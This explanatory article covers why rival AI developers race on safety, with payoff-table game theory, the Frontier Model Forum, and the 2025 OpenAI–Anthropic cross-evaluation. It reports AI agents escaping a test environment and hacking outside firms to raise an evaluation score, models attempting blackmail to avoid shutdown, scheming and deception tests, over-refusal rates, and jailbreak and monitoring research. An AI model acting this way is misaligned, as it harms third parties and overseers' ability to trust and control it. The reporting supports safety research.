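# Cooperation for safe AI development: joint research, outside oversight and rewards for safety

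## Why rival AI developers may neglect safety, and what makes cooperation rational

Cooperation for safe AI development means that competing AI companies maintain an agreed level of investment in safety while competing in everything else. The most important companies here are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. They depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, study and run AI models. Compute and good researchers are both scarce, and a company that gets ahead can secure more of each.

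In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that a race between AI companies could push safety below the level the companies would prefer. All three gave their affiliation as OpenAI, one of the companies in that race. They used some simple game theory to argue for four remedies: make opportunities for cooperation known, do research jointly, open development to outside oversight, and reward safe conduct.

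### How a race eats into safety

Safety work takes money and time. A developer has to test its system, study how people might misuse it, and sometimes delay a release or drop a product. The product may also perform worse on measures customers care about, like a self-driving car with a capped speed. The extra money and time, or the lost performance, are usually called the safety tax.

A company with no rivals would still spend something on safety, because dangerous products sell badly and attract lawsuits. Rivals make time more valuable, because the first company to market can lock in customers who would find it hard to switch, and can hire talent and buy hardware before they run short. If one company cuts its testing to ship sooner, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs too. Once they have all done so, their places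 in the race are roughly the same as if nobody had cut testing, but their systems are riskier. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme case in which companies keep cutting until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

Rival AI developers face a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Here, to "cooperate" is to keep up an agreed level of investment in safety, and to "defect" is to invest less in order to move faster. Some collective action problems are good for the public, such as price wars, which benefit customers. In a race to the bottom on safety, however, people outside the industry share the losses.

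### Why markets, courts and regulators may not be enough

Drug companies also gain by being early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because regulation, liability and the market make a drug company bear the consequences of its own failures. They thought all three pressures were weaker in AI.

Buyers can only punish a developer for an unsafe product if they can tell it is unsafe. Few customers can judge the safety of a complex machine-learning model, and waiting for failures to reveal the risk is a poor method when a failure might be irreversible. The developer may not know the risk either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. An overconfident company can therefore underinvest in safety without meaning to.

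Liability works when the injured party can find the culprit and the culprit can pay. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who never bought the product. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Those victims could identify who was responsible, but for a diffuse harm, such as a loss of trust in online information, there may be no single company to sue. A disaster could also cost more than any company or insurer can pay, and a company that can lose no more than it owns has little financial reason to consider damage beyond that amount.

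Like buyers, regulators lack information, so they may be too strict or too lax. Companies can also move to countries with looser rules, and rules take time to write. The 2019 analysis is partly out of date here, because little regulation was aimed at AI then. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind the state laws treat public protection as a question that is still open and that the race makes more urgent.

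Rapid progress makes all of this harder. Lawsuits and lost sales come after the harm, so they may be too late to matter if one system leaps years ahead of the rest. In 2019, such sudden jumps in capability were a hypothesis. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation.

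### The payoff table

Take two similar companies, each of which can cooperate or defect. Four numbers describe what a company expects to get:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

So b is the payoff of being careful alone and c the payoff of cutting corners alone. Let p be the chance, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is rational when

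pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Collecting terms gives p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). The left side is what the company gains by matching a careful rival instead of exploiting it, multiplied by the probability that the rival is careful. The right side is what the company loses by being the only careful one, multiplied by the probability that the rival is not careful. Changing any of the five quantities can change whether the inequality holds, and these are the five factors that Askell and colleagues name. (They swap b and c when restating the factors in one footnote, but their table and inequality use the letters as above.) Most of the everyday examples below come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper.

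| Factor | Change needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | raise p | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | raise a | Fraud and risk specialists from different firms swap methods that help them all |
| Low exposure | raise b | The EU bars electronics with lead solder, so a firm that complies loses nothing to one that does not |
| Low advantage | lower c | A maker of non-standard USB connectors ends up with a plug that fits nothing |
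| Shared downside | lower d | After the Three Mile Island accident the US nuclear industry set up its own inspection body |

A company acts on what it thinks the payoffs are, so its beliefs about all five matter as well as the facts. Correcting a mistake about c can therefore have the same effect as changing c.

### A worked example

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to cooperate by being careful or defect by neglecting safety. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. For a company that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 4p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so cooperating is better when p is above one half. A company that gives its rival a 60 percent chance of being careful should be careful too. At 40 percent it should defect, even though both companies would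 be better off if both cooperated. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Under an older definition, a situation was a collective action problem only if defecting was better whatever the others did. Askell and colleagues deliberately loosened this to require only that defecting look better given what one expects of the others, so a Stag Hunt counts whenever trust is too low.

If c rises to 5, cutting corners against a careful rival beats mutual care. Cooperating is still worth 4p, but defecting is now worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is exactly 1 more at every value of p. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust doesn't help here, because even a company certain that its rival will be careful gains by defecting.

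Paying a company a reward of more than 1 for cooperating, whatever its rival does, makes cooperation the better choice. An audit has the same effect if the chance of catching a defector times the penalty is more than 1. With a penalty of 10, a one-in-eight chance of detection is enough (1.25), but a one-in-twenty chance is not (0.5). Rewards and expected penalties add up, so combining the weaker audit with a reward of 0.6 would also be enough (1.1).

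If c stays at 5 but mutual carelessness is ruinous, with d = −1, defecting is worth 6p − 1, and cooperation pays only when p is *below* one half. Each company would rather be careful alone than share in a disaster, but would most like to be careless while the other is careful. More trust then makes cooperation less likely, an exception that Askell and colleagues note in passing. It deserves more attention because many people fear that AI will cause a shared catastrophe.

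Developers may be in different games for different decisions, and which of these games they are in is an empirical question. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI safety risks, models races for capability as Prisoner's Dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt, and brinkmanship as Chicken, the usual name for the variant in which mutual defection is ruinous.

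### Do developers reason this way?

Their published policies suggest that they do. Anthropic used to commit itself to certain safeguards whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it withdrew part of that commitment, citing a collective action problem. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research while the least careful companies set the pace. In the table's terms, Anthropic was saying that b is very low. It kept other commitments that apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, which amounts to a threshold on p. Similarly, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to confirm the change in risk first and to announce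 the adjustment.

Blaming rivals also gives a company a convenient excuse, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote in the old policy already contained an escape clause, so its commitments had always been conditional in principle. They still think the collective action problem is real. They also report that Anthropic lost some trust over the change, and worry that other companies will use it to justify weakening their own promises. Each developer would then have less reason to expect the others to cooperate, and so less reason to cooperate itself.

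Staff and outsiders describe the race similarly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, even though he wants Amodei to have much less power. Investors add to the pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. Martin argues in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the likely market reaction gives even executives who sincerely want to slow down a strong incentive not to.

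In an online experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played two-player races. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the chance that a winner would lose everything earned in the task. Neither raising the maximum chance of that loss from 60 to 90 percent nor players' measured appetite for risk made a significant difference to how they played. However, when the race was level, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Falling behind also pushed players toward Unsafe choices, though this result was less robust.

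These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the researchers call them associations. The game also leaves out shared harm. Two Unsafe players earned more per round than two Safe ones, and each player risked only a private setback, so an accident could not hurt the other player or the public. The game supports the claim that people respond to carelessness with carelessness, but it provides little evidence about how a developer's board would act when facing the risk of a shared disaster.

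### What the model assumes

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a pessimistic case. They assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but there may be none, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and enter a market whose rules are already clear. Some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If so, c is smaller, and so is the problem. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this and warn that the assumption could become self-fulfilling.

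A model in which companies either cooperate or don't is also too simple. A company can invest a little less in safety than it promised, or fall short without noticing, and its rivals may be unable to tell. Without a clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it, companies don't know when to respond.

By contrast, leaving out time makes cooperation look harder in a single-shot table than it is, unless progress is so fast that there is effectively only one round. Companies interact repeatedly, so a defector can expect retaliation and a cooperator can expect something in return. That lowers the effective c and raises the effective a, and can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into something closer to a Stag Hunt. Askell and colleagues left the dynamics informal, but economists such as Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, have since modelled how fast rivals race.

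### What each remedy is supposed to change

| Remedy | Factors it should move | How |
|---|---|---|
| Make opportunities for cooperation known | All five | Corrects the belief that rivals' interests clash more than they do; lets each company know that the others share its worries |
| Joint research | All five | Shared solutions make safety cheaper; working together shows who is doing what |
| Outside oversight | High trust, low exposure, low advantage, shared downside | Lets others check a company's statements; if openness grows in small steps, there is less to gain by defecting at any one of them |
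| Rewards for safety | All five, if done well | Praise, money, legal penalties, or early access to new compute |

Three of the four remedies affect every factor, so the list does not help much in choosing between them. The worked example is more useful. With c at 3, anything that raises p above one half is enough, and a credible public statement or a joint project might do it. With c at 5, a remedy has to change the payoffs or correct a company's misjudgement of them, and information about a rival's good intentions achieves nothing in a single round. Information is worth more in a repeated race, because a company can only retaliate against a defection it has noticed.

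## Making opportunities for cooperation known

Telling companies more about one another changes what they believe about the race, and so what they do. Askell and colleagues wanted to correct mistaken beliefs, including that developers can safely ignore the risks and that beating rivals matters more than doing well.

A company that knows a rival is working on a safety problem can join in or pick another problem. If it hears about a weakness a rival has found, it can fix the same weakness in its own models, so both companies gain more from being careful. It may also help to know how far ahead a rival is, but this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

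### Why each company must know that the other knows

In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a company does better by being careful only if there is more than a 50 percent chance, by its own estimate, that its rival will be careful too. Suppose companies A and B would each be careful if they expected the same of the other, and A privately learns this about B. B still gives A only a 40 percent chance of being careful, so B will cut its testing. A can work this out, so it cuts its testing as well, even though it knows B would rather not race. Now suppose B learns the same about A, but A doesn't know this. A still expects B to cut its testing, so A still cuts its own, and the companies race even though each knows the other would rather not.

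A public statement solves this by making the shared worry common knowledge. Each company sees the statement and sees that the other has seen it, so both know of the worry, both know that both know, and so on. Askell and colleagues thought this could be critical for starting cooperation, especially between countries with different languages and cultures. One of their examples was the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose signatories committed in abstract terms to avoiding an arms race. Employees of rival companies made a similar worry public when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, but most employees don't set their company's safety budget.

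### The Frontier Model Forum

The main private channel between frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit launched in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier models (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what it should cover.

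The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) outlines the terms for sharing information. Members may tell each other about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and about threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model. They may also report "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. Recipients can use the information for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety or security. For example, a company may use a rival's list of jailbreaks to strengthen its own safeguards, but not to make its product more attractive in other ways. This reduces the competitive advantage a company loses by telling a rival something useful.

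None of these categories covers how much a company spends on safety, which tests it has skipped or when it plans its next release. Rivals would need this information to judge whether the company is keeping up its investment in safety. The agreement therefore does more to increase the benefits of cooperation than to help companies see whether others are cooperating.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update says that sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the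 full agreement is not public and that it is unclear whether or how anyone would enforce it. The commenter still sees some promise in private channels, because a company's lawyers and press office may let it show rivals research that they would not let it publish.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing information quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or losing an advantage to competitors. If joining a sharing scheme triggers a legal duty to report incidents, companies will hold back. Competition law adds a separate risk when rivals exchange information.

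The group sharing information is also small. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies and to build channels to governments. In May it was still working on both, and in June its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed the same six members in testimony to Congress. None of them is Chinese, and members have reportedly used the Forum against Chinese developers. According to Bloomberg, as cited in the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies training models on the outputs of American ones. This cooperation protects the members' lead, so it is weak evidence that they would share information that might slow them down.

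Those three companies are also planning a standards body. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September 2026, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would be modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

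### Safety frameworks and research agendas

A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Because these frameworks are public, they can create common knowledge in a way that a confidential exchange can't. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a few developers had published frameworks, 13 more promised to do so under commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In China, 17 companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments.

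Rivals can also learn from a framework which of a company's promises are conditional, as some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's are, so a careless company can see in advance how others might respond. But a framework only states what a company intends to do, and others need a way to check that the company has done it.

The Frontier Model Forum has tried to bring frameworks closer together through a series of technical reports, the latest of which, from February 2026, covers cyber risks. Its shorter briefs, listed in its *Publications*, serve as a loose research agenda. Topics in 2026 include monitoring a model's written reasoning, securing AI agents and testing for weapons risks in several languages. The list shows what members consider important, but not who is working on which problem. Askell and colleagues had asked for a thorough map of possible collaborations across organisations and borders.

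Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety, published in interim form in May 2024. Bucknall and colleagues think such reports can help rivals agree on the evidence, but warn that governments may try to distort the findings.

### Which safety research could rival states share?

Sharing is harder between rival states, which worry about spying and sabotage as well as lost business. Bucknall and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, compared four areas of technical AI safety. For each, they considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm.

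| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

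Verification here means checking a claim, such as how much compute went into training a model. This rarely makes the model more capable, and the parties can agree beforehand on what inspectors may see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, limited surveillance flights to certified sensors with a set resolution. The main danger is that one side hides a backdoor in the checking system and uses it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building these systems in the open and paying people to find flaws.

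Protocols are written standards and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They score best because they mostly record what everyone already knows. But they carry political risks, since states and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train other systems. Evaluations are risky because measuring a dangerous capability requires techniques that draw out the model's best performance, and these techniques can also make the model more useful, as the instruction to think step by step did. Tests for weapons risks may also require knowledge that governments keep secret.

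These ratings are judgements argued from examples, and they leave out benefits. Writing down what everyone already knows, for instance, may be safe partly because it tells a rival little, which would also limit its benefit. Bucknall and colleagues also don't think rivals should avoid the two riskier areas. The British and American AI safety institutes have jointly tested models, including OpenAI's o1, although their governments are allies.

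Even enemies have shared safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information, and the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had the devices. A company with a simple fix for a dangerous flaw may be in a similar position. It has more reason to hesitate before sharing information about the Forum's "capabilities of concern", since describing how it measured a capability may help a rival to produce it.

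### How knowing one's position can raise the risk

Information about safety problems is different from information about who is leading the race to develop AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which knowing who is leading can be harmful.

In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, x, is a random number between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, and the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

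A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 don't know any capabilities, including their own, each has an even chance of winning. Starting from complete safety, a team that gave up a small amount of safety δ would raise its chance of winning by δ/2, but would also raise its chance of winning and causing a disaster by δ/2. Cutting safety therefore gains nothing, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

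If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/2. Weak teams take more risk because they would probably lose otherwise. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and the other team could win with any safety level below 0.3. At e = 1 the other team has nothing to lose by cutting safety that far, so it would. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2. It then scores 1.3, which its rival can match only by cutting its own safety to zero. The risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.75, for a risk of 25 percent.

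Now suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.4. With public information, the leader sees that it is 1.1 ahead and can be completely safe. With private information, it would still have chosen a safety level of 0.75. Openness therefore reduces risk when the teams' capabilities are far apart but increases it when they are close. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk is 5/12 with public information and 1/3 when each team knows only its own capability.

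Armstrong and colleagues noted that public information can instead be safer when enmity between teams is low and cutting safety makes a large difference to who wins. For example, with enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the model gives a risk of 5/9 with private information and 5/12 with public information.

### When revealing capabilities lowers the risk

Research also involves luck, which the rule that the highest score always wins leaves out. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but gave the weaker side a chance. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

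exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

Here m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a higher score wins. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows without limit the model becomes Armstrong's. Two states with the same capability and safety level each have a 50 percent chance of winning. If one lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance rises to 55 percent at m = 2 and to 88 percent at m = 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. In the example they plotted, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the less risky option switched at m = 6. Two rivals that know they are close become much more careful as luck matters more, because cutting corners gains them less. When capabilities are secret, much of the danger comes from weak states that fear they are behind, and those states respond more slowly as the role of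 luck grows.

The two models are more consistent with each other than their headline results suggest. Both have the same basic trade-off, and in both, high enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues studied the extreme case in which luck plays no part, while Emery-Xu and colleagues studied the whole range. In both models, teams that know no one's capability are at least as safe as teams that know only their own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's frontier developers have far more evidence about what they can build.

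Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases, but they chose the cases to fit its categories. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and American planners built quickly because they believed they were far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information might have prevented that race. The case shows why rivals need information they can check rather than boasts. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race in space, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later.

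Whether frontier developers should reveal their positions depends partly on how decisive their race is, meaning how far a small lead settles it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness early in research, and high decisiveness near the end or in well-understood fields. In 2023 they warned that hype about rapid progress could make a race riskier, and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. That estimate now looks dated, given Amodei's account of drastically faster progress since the summer of 2026. Fast progress does not prove that the race is decisive, but companies that believe it is will behave accordingly. Telling such companies that they are level with each other could be dangerous.

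Both models set in advance what each side knows, and neither includes agreements. The sides learn about capabilities, not intentions or spending on safety, so the models don't show that disclosing a jailbreak or a safety budget would raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Hidden capabilities would also make it harder for companies to trust a promise to pace development.

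Some agreements depend on knowing who is ahead. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, a leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees to stay out of one dangerous technology. According to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the leader has a reason to offer this deal if the two are not too close. OpenAI made a related promise in 2018, to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI can't keep that promise unless it knows how close the other project is to building it.

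## Joint research and testing by competitors

Competitors can also do safety work together, which splits the cost and shows each what the other is doing. But the partners are still rivals, and the closer they work, the more each could lose if the other misused what it saw. The main forms, from the shallowest to the deepest, are:

| Form | What each party puts in | What it gets | What could leak |
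|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmarks and datasets | Test questions, tools, staff time | Comparable results without building the same test twice | Test answers, which a developer can train on |
| Jointly written papers | Researchers' time and findings | Pooled evidence and a shared position | Unpublished results and research plans |
| Cross-evaluation | Access to its models, plus its own tests | Tests that its own staff did not design | Weaknesses in its models; private test methods |
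| Pooled funds | Money | Research by outsiders | Very little |
| A common laboratory | Money, compute, staff, perhaps models | Facilities too expensive for one party | Training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Merging or leaving the race | Its independence, or its chance of winning | Fewer competitors and perhaps a share of the winner's gains | In a merger, nearly everything |

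### Benchmarks, datasets and papers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Once it is public, rivals can use it without negotiating with anyone. Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents build test environments for other models. Any competitor can run it.

Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme also worked with researchers at another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, to generate more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between competing principles. According to Anthropic, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. The scenarios also exposed contradictions in a specification, the document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. However, publishing tests allows companies to train their models on the questions, which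 raises scores without making the models safer.

Joint papers require more trust, because researchers have to show each other unfinished work. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second AI can read it for signs of planned misbehaviour. The paper argued that such monitoring is useful but fragile. Developers could lose it by training models to produce reasoning that merely looks good, or by adopting designs that reason in numbers instead of words. The paper urged developers to measure how well monitoring works and to consider the results when training and releasing models.

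Keeping AI reasoning readable is a collective action problem. If a design with unreadable reasoning performs better, a company that rejects it gives up performance for safety, a loss known as a safety tax. The paper showed each company that researchers at its rivals also valued readable reasoning, but it did not commit any of the companies to anything.

A later collaboration had the same limitation. In 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning co-wrote a paper with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports their warning that AI companies have often failed to deploy safeguards on the models they use internally.

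### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They published their findings together that August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. All the models were already publicly available, and the testers used them through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have blocked many of the tests, but the models kept whatever caution they had learned in training.

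OpenAI's tests covered four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Following the right instructions | Users try to extract a secret password or override the operator's rules | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100 percent on the password test; the Claude models did best when instructions conflicted |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models |
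| Not inventing facts | Factual questions without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70 percent; o3 answered far more often but made more errors |
| Not scheming | 13 tasks that reward deception, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall; there was almost no difference between the companies |

In one of the scheming tasks, a model had to tidy up a script that measured a success rate. The model had information that its research funding would stop if the rate was too high, and OpenAI checked whether it would plant bugs to lower it. OpenAI used other tasks to check whether a model would break a promise to its supervisor or claim to have finished an impossible job.

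Anthropic focused on what a model might do with more freedom. It used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations and an investigator agent to run 50 longer audits of each model. Its staff also built fictional scenarios by hand. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, none of the models was egregiously misaligned, but all of them would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a scenario gave them a strong motive and an easy opportunity.

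The models differed most clearly in their willingness to assist misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. The summary says they often needed little persuasion, whereas heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* describes repeated requests and flimsy excuses, such as claiming to do research to prevent harm. Anthropic also found some sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in every model except o3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

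Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. The company had little commercial reason to publish this result, so publishing it is some evidence that the testers were honest. However, o3 wrongly refused about 4 percent of requests in extreme cases, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4.

### What the two companies learned

OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems it was already working on, including sycophancy and models helping with misuse, but it valued the tests in areas it had covered less, such as whether a model would report its operator's crimes. Anthropic said that it had learned about the limits of its own models from OpenAI's findings, and that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its tools.

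Some of the lessons were about the tests themselves. OpenAI used an AI grader to mark answers to its jailbreak questions. Its staff checked a large sample of the failures by hand and concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models came from grading errors. The grader tended to recognise a blunt refusal but miss a polite redirection, which was more common in the Claude models' answers. A company that tests only models with its own style of refusing might never notice such a flaw.

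OpenAI also found that o3's written reasoning usually included an explicit intention to lie. Opus 4's reasoning often contained no such language even when the model went on to deceive, so it was harder to monitor. This difference supports the 2025 paper's warning that readable reasoning is fragile, and OpenAI could not have found it by testing only its own models.

Neither set of results ranks the models fairly. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming tasks to catch its own smaller reasoning models, and human testers had written its instruction-conflict prompts while attacking particular models. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the results, and most of its tests used a text format that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. All the scenarios were artificial, so the rates do not measure how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The results were also dated by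 the time they were published, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.

The exercise also left out much that a rival would want to know, including how the other company's unreleased models behave and how much it spends on safety. In the payoff table, cross-evaluation increases the benefit of mutual care because each company gets useful tests from the other. It does less to build trust, because a released model's good behavior is weak evidence of how careful its developer will be six months later.

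On 1 August 2025, weeks before the reports came out, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool before GPT-5 launched, which Anthropic called a violation of its terms. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. A rival can use the same interface to look for dangerous behaviour or to study a competing product, and the interface's owner may not be able to tell which the rival is doing.

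### The failed repeat and testing by governments

After the exercise, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for AI companies to test each other's models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. The two companies tried to arrange a more formal version in 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they came close to an agreement. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the proposed contract would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and both would have guaranteed not to keep the other's data.

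Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the two companies dropped the deal after it had reached the contract stage. He blames a structural trap that he says no voluntary agreement can escape. One failed negotiation is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the companies had completed an informal exercise a year earlier. The failure does show that agreement was hard to reach even on terms that excluded the most sensitive models from testing.

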